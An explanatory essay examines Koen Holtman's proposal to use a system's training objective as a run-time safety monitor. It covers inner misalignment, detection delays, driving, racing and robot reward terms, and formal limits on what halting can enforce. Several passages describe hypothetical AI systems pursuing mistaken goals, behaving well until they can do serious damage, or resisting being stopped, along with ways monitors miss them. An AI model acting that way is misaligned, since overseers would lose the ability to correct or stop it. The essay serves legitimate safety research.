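# Using an AI system's training objective as a safety monitor during deployment

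## The proposal to monitor the training objective, and the first objection

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring its behaviour with a function that a computer can evaluate, and adjusting the system until it scores well. After training, the function no longer influences what the system does. One proposal for limiting the harm such systems might cause is to keep computing the function while people use the system, and to stop the system safely if the score becomes very low. The proposal targets failures in which a system has learned to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

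Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect who works on AI safety, made the proposal in a 2019 comment on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. A reply in the same thread objected that a score computed after a catastrophic act comes too late. Holtman answered that many objectives yield a running score, and that a bad running score is worth having even if it catches only some failures.

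### Training objectives and learned goals

Both sides of the exchange used terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The training objective (the paper's "base objective") is the function used to score candidate behaviour during training. Depending on the method, it is a measure of error with the sign reversed, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less, or a fitness score. The learned goal (the paper's "mesa-objective") is the criterion the trained system uses to choose among its possible actions. In the paper's usage, a system has a learned goal only if it searches internally for options that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no such goal, because the search for a working design was done by its designer.

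*The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), by evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, is the essay under which Holtman commented. It is a chapter of the same paper, which the same five authors posted on 4 June 2019 (evhub is Hubinger's user name on the forum). It puts the relation between the two functions into a formula:

θ* = argmax_θ E(O_base(π_θ)), where π_θ = argmax_π E(O_mesa(π | θ))

Here θ stands for the parameters of the trained system, π_θ for its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions), O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the learned goal. Training picks the parameters whose policy earns the highest expected score. The learned goal appears only in the second half of the line, so it affects that score only through the policy. If two learned goals lead to the same actions on the training data, training does not favour either. The formula is slightly idealised because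 it assumes that the system pursues its learned goal perfectly.

A cleaning robot shows how this can go wrong. Suppose training rewards the robot for cleaning, but it learns to pursue a large amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In the training rooms, the easiest way to collect dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot cleans well and earns a good score. Once deployed, it finds a more plentiful source in the soil of a potted plant and empties the pot.

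The robot's failure is a case of inner misalignment, a mismatch between the learned goal and the training objective. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and what the designers want. It would have arisen if the designers had scored the state of the floor and forgotten that they also cared about the plants. The example also depends on a difference between design time, when developers train and test the system, and run time, or deployment, when it is in use. Any difference between the situations in these two periods is a distribution shift. Here, the shift is that the robot can get dust in a way that wasn't available during training.

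This kind of failure may not appear as soon as a system is deployed. evhub and colleagues also imagine a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which cleans only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It stops cleaning when it corrects that belief. In another of their examples, a system starts with a simple, harmless strategy for reaching its goal and needs a long time in operation to find a complicated, harmful one. Both systems could pass any test developers ran before release, which is a reason to keep checking them afterwards.

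### Holtman's argument

Holtman started from two mismatches. The objective that designers write down captures what they want imperfectly, and training then produces a system whose goal matches that objective imperfectly. He saw a difference between the two that the essay had not used. Nobody can write a program that computes exactly what the designers want, but the training objective is "by nature computable", because training could not otherwise use it to choose between candidates. A machine can therefore check whether a system departs from its training objective (inner misalignment), but not whether that objective departs from what the designers want (outer misalignment).

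If a computer can evaluate the objective at design time, it can typically evaluate it at run time too. Holtman's examples were a self-driving car and a racing car in a video game. While the trained system drives, another program can score the driving with the same function used in training. When the score is very low, a safety protocol takes over and, for instance, stops the car. Developers can decide what counts as very low by looking at the function's values over the training set.

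The program that does the scoring is a run-time monitor, a component separate from the trained system that evaluates the system's behaviour in use and can trigger an intervention. This intervention is called the fallback, and it might be a halt, a handover to a person or a switch to a simpler controller.

The argument depends heavily on the word "typically". Holtman gave one exception himself, an objective that exists only because people labelled every training example by hand. He expected the objective to be perfectly computable in the real world for many economically important uses, especially for systems that must plan sequences of actions towards a goal. He didn't support that expectation well enough, because a function can be computable even when its inputs are unavailable. For example, a car on the road has to estimate the position of each pedestrian, which a driving simulator holds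 exactly.

He was also unsure whether training in the paper was meant to end before deployment. He had assumed a one-off process in which training compares candidate systems in simulation and the best scorer is then deployed. Some of Hubinger's remarks suggested to him that training would keep adjusting the system as it runs, and he could not tell whether that would create new problems or block some solutions. Continued training seems to have both an advantage and a drawback for the monitor. A system that keeps learning in use must already have its objective computed there, so the monitor can use the score without extra computation. But the thresholds that developers set before release would then be based on an earlier version of the system.

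One attraction of the idea is that the monitor requires no knowledge of the learned goal. Nobody has to inspect the network to learn whether the robot is pursuing dust or clean floors, or whether it has a goal in any strict sense. The monitor scores behaviour, so it treats a competent system with the wrong goal the same as a confused one. This is mostly an advantage for safety, but it means that an alarm is poor evidence of which problem occurred.

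This also spares the proposal one difficulty with the vocabulary. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* points out that the training objective and the learned goal are functions of different types, and so in general not comparable. Training objectives rank whole systems, whereas learned goals rank the outputs of one system, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to "agree". A monitor never has to compare them, but it does run into a related problem. In the formula above, training maximises an expected value, while a monitor in use has only one stretch of behaviour in one place to evaluate. A system that does well on average can still behave badly for a short period, and the monitor has to distinguish it from a system that does badly on average.

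Others reject the division of the problem into an inner and an outer half. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises a post in which the researcher Alex Turner attacked the common strategy of capturing what people want very closely in a loss function, training on it, and getting the system to care only about optimising it. Turner argued that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Holtman's monitor does not need the last step, because it is meant for cases where the system cares about something else. It does need a weaker form of the first step. Unacceptable behaviour must reliably score low on the objective, but good behaviour can be ranked in any order. An objective that developers chose only because it trains well might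 fail even this weaker requirement.

### "Too late", and the running score

The reply to Holtman was that computing the objective in deployment would probably require running the system, letting it act in the real world, and then checking how good the action was. If the action was catastrophically bad, the check would come too late to prevent the harm.

The same delay exists during training, but there it can be harmless. In another discussion, Holtman said he had in mind training that runs many candidates in a virtual environment, and he accepted that training in a real environment would need additional safety measures. A simulated car can crash a thousand times without hurting anyone while the scoring function records each crash, but on a real road the function would record even the first crash only after the harm had occurred.

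Holtman suspected that the objection assumed pass/fail objectives, which produce a single value at the natural end of a run, such as whether the car avoided crashing or the robot swept the whole floor. He had been thinking of objectives that add up increments during the run, so that a monitor can read the current score at any time.

In a toy case from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so it may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned to reach red things heads for the red objects and scores 0. An agent still on its way to a blue door has also scored 0 so far, so the score cannot distinguish the two until some time limit runs out. If the objective also rewarded each step that brought the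 agent closer to a door, their scores would begin to differ within a few moves.

Holtman described his halting rule in words. Written out, with r(t) for the increment that the objective assigns to time step t, it comes in two natural versions:

Running sum: S(t) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(t); halt at the first t for which S(t) < c(t).

The monitor computes the mean of the training objective r over the last w steps, M(t) = (r(t − w + 1) + … + r(t)) / w. It halts the system at the first step t for which M(t) < c, where c is a fixed threshold.

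Here w is the number of recent steps in the window, and c, or c(t), is the threshold. The threshold for the sum has to change with time. If the increments are never negative, the sum never falls, so once the system has passed a fixed threshold, that threshold will never trigger again.

The choice of version greatly affects the detection delay, the time between the start of bad behaviour and the alarm. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point for every minute in which it removes a normal amount of dust from the floor, and nothing for a minute spent in a flower pot. With a ten-minute window and a threshold of 0.8, the monitor halts the robot in the third bad minute, when the mean drops to 0.7, whether the robot had worked well for an hour or a year. With a running sum and a threshold of 0.8 points per minute of service, the alarm comes in the 26th bad minute if the robot had worked well for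 100 minutes, and in the 251st if it had worked well for 1,000. A longer good record lets the robot misbehave for longer before the alarm, so a monitor that is meant to detect a change of behaviour late in service needs some way to reduce the influence of old points.

The example also shows the rule's weaknesses. The monitor would halt a robot with the right goal in a room that is already clean, because that robot also removes no dust. This would be a false halt, an intervention when the behaviour was acceptable. And if the designers had scored the dust that goes into the vacuum cleaner, the score would rise as the pots emptied. The robot's goal would then match its training objective, so the fault would be an outer misalignment, which a monitor built on that objective could never detect. evhub and colleagues describe another robot that values sweeping dusty floors and scatters the dust again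 so it can sweep more. An objective that counts only dust removed would reward this indefinitely, while one that also subtracts dust put back would show a mean near zero.

The environment can also cause a delay, whatever window the monitor uses. In another of the essay's examples, a button turns on a lamp ten seconds after an agent presses it, and the training objective depends only on the lamp. While the wire works, an agent that has learned to value pressing the button behaves exactly like one that has learned to value the light. If the wire breaks during deployment, the agent that values pressing keeps pressing. A monitor that scores the lamp must wait ten seconds after a press before the missing light is evidence of a problem.

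### How far the rejoinder goes

Holtman's rejoinder deals well with one reading of the objection, that the score arrives only at the end of the run. But the objection in the reply was stronger, because it was about checking an action after the system has taken it, and an incremental score still measures only what the system has already done. If the harm is gradual, the monitor prevents most of it. For example, the robot spoils some of the soil in one pot, but the rest of the plants survive. If the harm happens in a single step, the increment for that step may be enormous and the alarm immediate, but halting the system then prevents only later harm.

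The monitor's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether smaller failures come before the large one and whether the objective penalizes them. A car that drifts across lanes and follows too closely before it hits something gives a monitor several chances to catch the problem, provided that the objective scores lane position and following distance. If the objective scores only collisions, the monitor gives no warning before the first one. Holtman wrote that the technique is "not supposed to be a watertight way to eliminate all risks". He argued that past bad performance is a very useful safety signal, even though past good performance does not guarantee good performance in future. That seems right, but the technique gives no protection against a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues treat as one of the most dangerous.

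Holtman's monitor would measure the score after an action and would not extrapolate the action's long-term consequences, which he agreed would be difficult. A critic, a learned function that predicts the future score from the present state and a proposed action, could in principle veto an action before it happens, but the veto would rest on a prediction instead of a measurement. The critic must also be trained, and evhub and colleagues warn that a learned model of the training objective is itself underdetermined outside the training distribution. Its predictions would be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where inner misalignment is likely to appear.

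The exchange leaves three questions open, and answering one does not help with the others. The first is whether the score is available during deployment, with the inputs that the function needs. The argument from computability makes this plausible for a car or a game but leaves it open in other cases. The second is whether the score comes early enough, which depends on how the harm is spread over time and how soon the objective registers it. The third is whether the score is reliable, meaning that harmful behaviour scores low and acceptable behaviour does not. The flower pots and the clean room show two ways it can be unreliable.

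Stopping the system may not be safe. A vacuum cleaner can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. The system might also resist being stopped. Holtman had worked on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting. In a separate discussion, he noted that if designers write this property into the training objective, some of it may be lost in training, as with anything else they put there. He preferred to add the safety layer directly to the finished agent, although he was unsure whether or how this could be done with a neural network.

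## What an objective needs in order to be computed in deployment

Holtman infers that an objective that can be computed in training can also be computed in deployment. The objective's code can run on any computer, but its inputs, such as the positions of pedestrians, are often unavailable outside training.

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. At time step t, the environment is in state s(t), the system takes action a(t), and the training program computes a reward r(s(t), a(t)). The system receives only an observation o(t), which contains part of the information in the state. The training program can use the whole state because it runs the simulation. A deployed monitor has only the observations and readings from any extra sensors its builders install. It can compute r exactly only if this information determines every part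 of the state on which r depends; otherwise, it computes an estimate.

### Inputs that go missing

Correct labels are the clearest example of something an objective can need but lack in deployment. Developers train a system to find tumours in scans by comparing its answers with diagnoses that doctors have already made. A hospital then uses the system on scans that have no diagnosis yet, so it has nothing to compare the answers with. This is the exception Holtman allowed for, and it covers a large part of machine learning. Sometimes the label becomes available later. For example, an electricity company can score a forecast of tomorrow's demand the day after tomorrow. Some statistical tests can warn of problems without labels, but they measure something other than the training objective.

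An objective may also depend on simulator state that is unavailable in deployment, which is less obvious from reading the function. For example, the reward for a walking robot may depend on how fast its torso moves over the ground. Code can look up this speed in a simulator with one line, but the real robot may have no sensor that measures it.

When outcomes arrive late, the objective can eventually be computed, but it may still be useless for deciding when to halt the system. A bank can tell whether a loan was a good decision once the borrower repays or defaults, but by then a faulty system may have approved thousands more.

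Human ratings are a problem for both Holtman's conclusion and his premise that the objective must be computable, because people can help choose between candidates. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe how they picked the final version of GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. They saved versions at regular intervals, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and ran the remaining ones through a set of test scenarios. A committee then reviewed the results and videos and chose the versions that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers' opinions also counted in the last round. A program could compute the reward used to train these candidates but not the full criterion used to select the winner.

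A learned model can sometimes replace human judgement. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of traffic to reward driving the way people drive. A car's computer could calculate such a reward if it had good estimates of where the surrounding vehicles were, but the score would be only as trustworthy as the traffic model.

### Scoring a system and scoring a run

The remaining case, an average over the training distribution, is a difference in the type of thing that gets a score. In reinforcement learning the training objective is usually

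J(θ) = E[r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …]

where θ is again the system's parameters, γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and E averages over all the runs that the system might have in the training environment. J therefore scores a whole system, whereas a monitor can compute only the sum so far or the latest increment r(t) of one run.

A similar mismatch underlies the point, from *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, that training objectives and learned goals are not comparable in general. A reader of that post suggested a way to connect them. Suppose that the training objective has the form

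O(π) = E[u(x, π(x))]

where x is one instance of the task, π(x) is what the system does with it, and u scores that one output. Then u can rank single outputs, and it can be compared with a learned goal that also ranks outputs. The reader argued that such a u should exist for systems trained by gradient descent, because that method really does score outputs on sampled tasks.

The monitor needs this u. When developers train on a sum of rewards or an average of losses, they have already defined it. Some criteria can't be broken down this way. A rate of one crash per three million kilometres describes a fleet or a very long simulation and has no value for a single trip. A system's rank in a tournament between candidates also has no value for a single trip, because it depends on how the other candidates did.

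Even where u exists, a good step can have a low value. Suppose a car brakes hard because a child has run into the road. Braking incurs an immediate penalty for discomfort but avoids a much larger one for a collision. Training accounts for the avoided collision because it compares many runs, including some in which the car did not brake. A monitor that adds up the rewards of the one actual run records only the discomfort. Its threshold has to be low enough to tolerate such good actions, which makes it slower to react to bad ones.

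The average also depends on which situations went into it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), driving policies trained on 10 maps without human examples had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% in simulated traffic that followed a standard car-following formula. With 10,000 maps, the rate was 3.2%. An average over ten maps is therefore a poor guide to performance on other maps. A threshold based on scores from too narrow a training set has the same weakness, and it can cause false halts when the system is driving acceptably on harder roads.

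### What was GPT-3's training objective?

For some systems it is unclear what the training objective even is outside the training data. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned by adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the next word in passages from a large dataset. A participant on the AI Alignment Forum asked what its training objective was and considered four answers:

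- Predict the next word.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical Internet text from 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the dataset, with the weights that the developers gave to its parts.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the passages GPT-3 actually saw, with weights to match.

The two answers that mention the dataset describe the training most faithfully, but they give no value for a prompt that is not in it. On either of them GPT-3 can't score badly on a new prompt, because it has no score there, and inner misalignment in deployment becomes impossible by definition. One participant defended the dataset answer and accepted this consequence. For text outside the dataset, he or she argued, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received, only about the signal it would have received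 if the text had been included. (The discussion also established that the last two answers were the same in substance, since "the training data" normally means the data the model saw.)

A hypothetical signal would be enough for a monitor, but the monitor needs the true next word to compute it. When GPT-3 reads a letter someone has written, that word is on the page, so the monitor can measure the prediction error. When GPT-3 writes a reply, the only next word available is the one it has just produced. Scoring that word would measure the probability the model assigned to it, and a fluent falsehood could score very well.

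The objective "predict the next word" gives a value for any text with a known continuation, but it doesn't specify which values are bad. Even a perfect predictor would have a large error on a page of random digits, so a fixed threshold would stop it when it was predicting as well as possible. Defining the objective as predicting typical Internet text from 2019 supplies a standard of comparison, but then someone has to decide whether a legal contract or a web page from 2026 is typical of that text.

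Another reply argued that the question should instead be what kind of model the developers wanted and why they expected training to produce it, since developers of language models mostly hope that the model will generalise in some better way than by minimising prediction error. This is a serious problem for a monitor that uses the original objective. A careful answer to a medical question may be an unlikely continuation of Internet text, and a monitor that penalised unlikely continuations would discourage the behaviour the developers wanted. Test suites and learned models of human preference are probably better for monitoring language models, although they have their own difficulties.

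The person who asked the question proposed keeping the ambiguity by listing the reasonable readings of the objective and calling a system misaligned in the clear cases where it fails all of them. A monitor could follow the same rule and halt only when the score is low on every reading. That would reduce false halts, but the monitor would miss a system that did well on one convenient reading and badly on the rest.

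### A driving reward, term by term

Holtman's main example was a self-driving car, and his claim can be checked in detail against a published driving reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself, and the simulator scored it every 0.3 seconds using a weighted sum of nine reward terms. The study took place only in simulation, so the sensors and delays in this table are inferred from what each term requires.

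| Term | What it scores | What a real car could use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at high speed | Accelerometers for a hard impact; cameras, radar or lidar for a light one | Very short, but always after contact |
| Leaving the road | Any part of the car beyond the road surface | A detailed map and a position estimate, or cameras that find the road edge | A fraction of a second |
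| Goal | Reaching waypoints and the destination | Satellite positioning and the planned route | Seconds to a whole trip |
| Velocity | Forward progress | Wheel-speed sensors | Almost none |
| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) beyond set limits | Accelerometers | A fraction of a second, for filtering |
| Lane | Driving in the right direction and near the lane centre | Cameras or a detailed map | A fraction of a second |
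| Reversing | Driving backwards | Wheel-speed sensors | Almost none |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | Cameras for the light, cameras or a map for the line | A fraction of a second, if the light is visible |
| Time step | A small charge for each step while the car is moving | A clock and wheel-speed sensors | None |

Holtman was largely right about this, because a well-equipped car could compute some version of every term, but those versions might not be good enough.

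To detect collisions, the simulator traces the path of each vehicle's corners between two steps and checks whether it crosses the rectangle that represents another vehicle. This works because the simulator has exact positions and sizes, but the same kind of test is much less reliable on data from real sensors. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Nine of them came from sensor noise or faulty starting positions, with other road users appearing inside the car's rectangle. On another benchmark, Waymax, the researchers judged that only five of 187 collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In 41.7% of the 187, the car was already colliding with something when the scenario began, and in most of the others a simulated driver did something like swerve into it.

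These figures come from benchmarks and do not give a false-alarm rate for real roads, where a car cannot start out overlapping a pedestrian. But they show that a collision term can be low for reasons unrelated to the system's goal, and that a person had to check each case to find out. On a real car, an accelerometer would remove most of the false collisions, but it would also miss some real ones, such as a light brush against a cyclist.

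Detecting when a car has left the road is difficult even in simulation. Gigaflow represents the road as four-sided tiles, each a metre long, and checks whether the car's centre and corners lie on a tile. It also checks for points beyond the road edge that fall inside the car's outline, which detects a car straddling a traffic island. As the policy improved, most of the remaining "off-road" events came from gaps between tiles, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by rounding errors in the map files. Gigaflow therefore allows a margin of 15 centimetres. To use the same margin, a car on a real street would need to know its position to within about 15 centimetres, and its map would need to include recent roadworks.

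Progress is easy to measure as speed, but speed is a poor indication of whether the car is going where its passenger asked. The goal term measures that, but it gives a reward only at waypoints and at the destination. After the first waypoint, Gigaflow spaces them 20 to 200 metres apart, which takes a car 2 to 20 seconds to cover at 36 km/h. A car in a traffic jam may receive no goal reward for many minutes, even if it is driving well. The goal term is still the one most likely to reveal that a car has learned to pursue the wrong goal competently.

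Even the comfort term is harder to compute on a real road than in simulation, although every modern car can measure its own acceleration. The simulated car's acceleration changes only when the policy picks a new value from a short list, and the simulated road has no potholes. A real accelerometer also records jolts from the road surface. The monitor has to filter these out, which takes time and also removes some of the jolts that bad driving causes.

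The stop-line term is probably the weakest. In nuPlan, the state of each traffic light comes from the recording car's sensors, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that this state is often wrong. Even in CARLA, a simulator that controls its own traffic lights, imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights accounted for 16% of the infractions that the benchmark attributed to the policy.

Gigaflow draws new reward weights for each simulated driver and gives them to the policy as input, so that one network learns many driving styles, including those of drivers who readily run red lights. A monitor needs one particular set of weights, and it would be sensible to choose a cautious set even if the car uses another. The choice matters because reasonable people disagree about the weights. Among the benchmarks, CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as much as a crash, while nuPlan doesn't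 penalize it at all.

The car would probably also use the same cameras and software to drive and to compute the score. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the policy drives on and the monitor records a clear road. The monitor can still catch a policy that pursues the wrong goal with correct information, which is the failure Holtman had in mind. It gives little protection against perception errors unless some of its inputs are independent of the policy's.

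Gigaflow also produced a critic, which gave low values to cars taking a corner too fast and to cars about to hit another vehicle. The critic has nearly the same network as the policy and uses the same kind of observations, so it could run in any car that can run the policy. It would respond to danger before the collision term did. Nobody has tested it as a monitor, and it would share the policy's perception errors.

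### A game that supplies every term

A racing car in a video game, Holtman's other example, fits his argument much better. The reward for GT Sophy has eight components, and Gran Turismo supplies the inputs to all of them:

- metres gained along the centre line of the track;
- time off the course, multiplied by the speed or its square;
- time in contact with a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed;
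- slipping of each of the four tyres;
- distance gained or lost relative to nearby opponents;
- any collision with another car;
- running into a car from behind, with a larger penalty at higher relative speed;
- collisions of a kind that the rules would probably treat as unsporting.

The agent acted ten times a second. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* describes a simpler time-trial version in which the progress reward also covers each 0.1-second decision. A monitor could therefore recompute the score almost immediately. The game both supplies and defines some of the inputs. Wurman and colleagues used the game engine to determine whether a car was off course, because the in-bounds areas do not exactly follow the edges of the track.

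Some small obstacles remain. The researchers discarded data affected by network delays because a late reading distorts any term that depends on elapsed time, and a monitor would have to do the same. The reward also varied between tracks. For example, on the Circuit de la Sarthe they dropped the tyre-slip penalty and added the penalty for unsporting collisions. A monitor using the wrong version of the reward would give misleading scores. Access to the inputs also depends on the game's owner, which had not enabled the agent's interface in commercial versions when the researchers published.

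The more important limitation is that Gran Turismo reports when two cars have touched, but not whether either driver deserves a penalty. In competitions, human stewards decide that using a lot of context, such as what the contact did to the other car's race. Sony's researchers wanted to train a classifier to assign blame, but according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, they did not have enough labelled collisions. They then wrote rules by hand, but agents found loopholes in every version. They eventually penalised every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for the worst kinds.

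Penalising all contact was a reasonable choice for training, but a monitor that used the same reward would penalise the agent even when another car hit it from behind. It would also miss some of what stewards care about. The GT Sophy team, trained with this reward, still received two penalties for excessive contact in the final race at Sarthe. The training objective can be computed fully from the game, but it leaves out the part of good racing that only people can judge.

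### Robots that cannot measure their own reward

Walking robots are the clearest example of how an objective that can be computed in training may not be computable in deployment. Engineers usually train them in simulation, because falls would damage a real robot, and then run the finished policy on the hardware. The policy receives only what the robot's sensors can provide. The critic, which helps train the policy and isn't used afterwards, can receive any information in the simulator.

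This arrangement requires researchers to list the quantities the real robot lacks. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists a humanoid's torso speed, the contact between its feet and the ground, and the current reward itself among the quantities that are "difficult to estimate accurately or unavailable on the real robot". For this robot, the researchers' description of the training setup contradicts Holtman's expectation.

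The reward published by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Booster Gym*, shows which parts go missing. Their humanoid learns to walk at a commanded speed. For forward motion it earns

exp(−(v_cmd − v)² / σ)

where v_cmd is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed of the torso, and σ sets how quickly the reward drops as the two diverge. The value is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a large error. A similar term covers sideways motion. Another subtracts 20 times the squared error in the height of the torso. The simulator gives torso speed and height to the critic, but the policy has to do without them.

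The robot can compute many other terms from its motors and its inertial sensor, which measures rotation and the direction of gravity. These terms describe how smoothly the robot moves, and penalise things such as leaning, jerky commands and fast joint movements. But the robot cannot compute most of the terms that reward it for doing its job. The positive weights in the reward add up to 5.525, and only 0.525 of that belongs to terms that need just a clock and the inertial sensor (staying up and turning at the commanded rate). The other 5.0 depends on the speed of the torso or the height of the feet above the ground.

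A robot that has learned to step in a steady rhythm, but not to travel, would march on the spot when told to walk forward. The measurable reward terms would all look good, because the robot is upright, moves smoothly and uses little energy. The forward-speed term would drop towards zero in the simulator but remain unknown on the robot. A monitor that used only the measurable terms would therefore miss the kind of failure it was built to catch. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which uses a reward with far fewer terms, also points to speed tracking as the main driver of walking.

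In *Booster Gym*, Wang and colleagues also set the total reward for a step to zero whenever it would be negative, so that the robot does not learn to fall over early to escape further penalties. A monitor should not copy this, because a slightly clumsy step and a disastrous one can then have the same score. It would need the sum from before the cut-off. Training ends a run when the torso is too low or too fast, which is already a simple halting rule, but it relies on the quantities that the policy does not receive.

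Other recent robots have similar gaps. For a 270-gram four-legged robot, *Around the World* (2026) gives the critic 22 values that are either unavailable or much noisier on the hardware, including the body's speed and its height above the terrain. *PhoneBot* (2026), a cheap humanoid that reuses smartphones, has a policy with 52 inputs and a critic with 120. The critic's inputs include body height, foot contacts and foot speed, which are available only in simulation. Neither critic could serve as a monitor in its present form, because each needs these missing or noisy values.

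Engineers have some ways to supply reward terms that are missing in deployment. In *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026), the policy that runs on the robot approximates simulator-only information from its recent observations. A monitor could use a similar estimator for the missing terms, although the estimator would itself be trained and might fail in unfamiliar conditions. Better sensors are more dependable where they are practical. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a motion-tracking system measures the speed of the torso, and a second robot, an arm attached to the learner, measures the forces on it. This works well in a laboratory, but most of the equipment has to stay there when the robot is deployed elsewhere.

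An older method calculates the torso's speed from the joint angles of whichever leg is on the ground. It needs no new equipment, but it assumes that the foot isn't sliding. On ice, the calculation could indicate steady progress while the robot's feet were slipping.

### Kinds of objective and their stand-ins

The same reward can belong to several rows of this table, since each of its terms has its own inputs.

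| Kind of objective | Available in use? | Delay | Usual stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the state of a game or program | Yes, if the owner gives access | One step (0.1 seconds in Gran Turismo) | None needed |
| Computed from the device's own sensors, such as comfort or joint speed | Yes, with noise | A fraction of a second | Filtered readings |
| Computed from simulator state, such as torso speed or exact positions | Only as an estimate | A fraction of a second | Estimates from other sensors, a learned estimator or external tracking |
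| Comparison with correct labels | Not until someone supplies the label | Hours to years, or for ever | Statistical tests without labels, or checks on a sample |
| Outcome at the end of a task | Yes | The length of the task or longer | Intermediate milestones, or a critic |
| Human ratings | Only while people keep rating | Minutes to days | A learned model of the ratings, or written rules |
| Error in predicting text | Only for text with a known continuation | Almost none for such text | Test suites, or a learned model of human preferences |
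| Average or rate over many situations | Not for a single run | Many runs | The score of one step or one run |

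## Formal results on what a monitor that halts can guarantee

Even a monitor that can compute the score at every step may not be able to prevent harm by halting the system. Computer scientists studying programs that enforce security rules on other programs worked out much of what halting can guarantee before Holtman's proposal. A firewall, for example, reads each message that a computer tries to send and blocks the ones that break its rules.

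### Rules that halting can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

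- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a run has broken the rule so far, no continuation can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens. Written out, with σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps:

If σ breaks the rule, then for some i every run that begins with σ[..i] breaks it.

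Informally, a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker define it as a property that any finite run can be extended to satisfy. A program that hasn't yet done the good thing could therefore still do it later, however long it has been running.

Halting a program can't enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens. If the monitor halts the program before the good thing happens, it never will, and if the monitor lets the program continue, the program may put the good thing off forever.

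Suppose a cleaning robot works in a flat divided into 20 cells, with a stairwell next to cell 20. Its owner has two rules: never enter the stairwell, and eventually sweep every cell. The robot breaks the stairwell rule the first time it moves into the stairwell, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A monitor with a map can check each proposed move against it and stop the robot before it enters the stairwell.

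Now suppose the robot has made 10,000 moves and swept every cell except cell 7. It has not broken the sweeping rule, because it could still sweep cell 7. The monitor therefore has no violation to detect, and halting the robot would ensure that cell 7 stays dirty.

A deadline turns the sweeping rule into a safety property, but a monitor that halts the robot still can't ensure that the floor gets swept. If the robot must sweep every cell within 200 moves, the monitor can prevent a breach by halting it after 199. The robot never makes a 200th move, so it hasn't broken the rule, but the floor is still dirty. If the deadline is an hour, halting can't even prevent a breach, because the hour passes whether the robot moves or not. Schneider used a similar rule, a limit in seconds on how long a user can be denied a resource, to show that halting can't enforce every safety property.

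Removing possible runs of a system never breaks a safety property, so a guarantee obtained by halting the system covers only harm, not whether the system does anything useful. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the stairwell rule.

Because a rule must judge each run on its own, it also can't be a limit on the average score that training maximises, which is one natural reading of Holtman's proposal. A monitor that halts can't enforce "the average score stays above c", because the same run could come from a system with a good average or a bad one. It needs a rule about the score of the run it is monitoring.

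### Enforcing a limit on the score in time

"The running score never falls below the threshold" is such a rule, and it is a safety property. If the score falls below the threshold at step 50, the rule stays broken even if the score recovers at step 60. Holtman's rule is therefore the right type for a monitor that halts.

In Schneider's scheme, the program submits each step before taking it, and the monitor either allows the step or terminates the program. Holtman's monitor measures the score after the system has acted, so it detects the breach too late to prevent it. To enforce the rule, a monitor must receive each action before it takes effect, work out how the action would change the score, and be able to block the action.

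The monitor can compute some penalties from the robot's command alone, such as a penalty for sending a violent command to its motors. But a penalty for hitting a vase depends on where the robot ends up, which the monitor can only predict.

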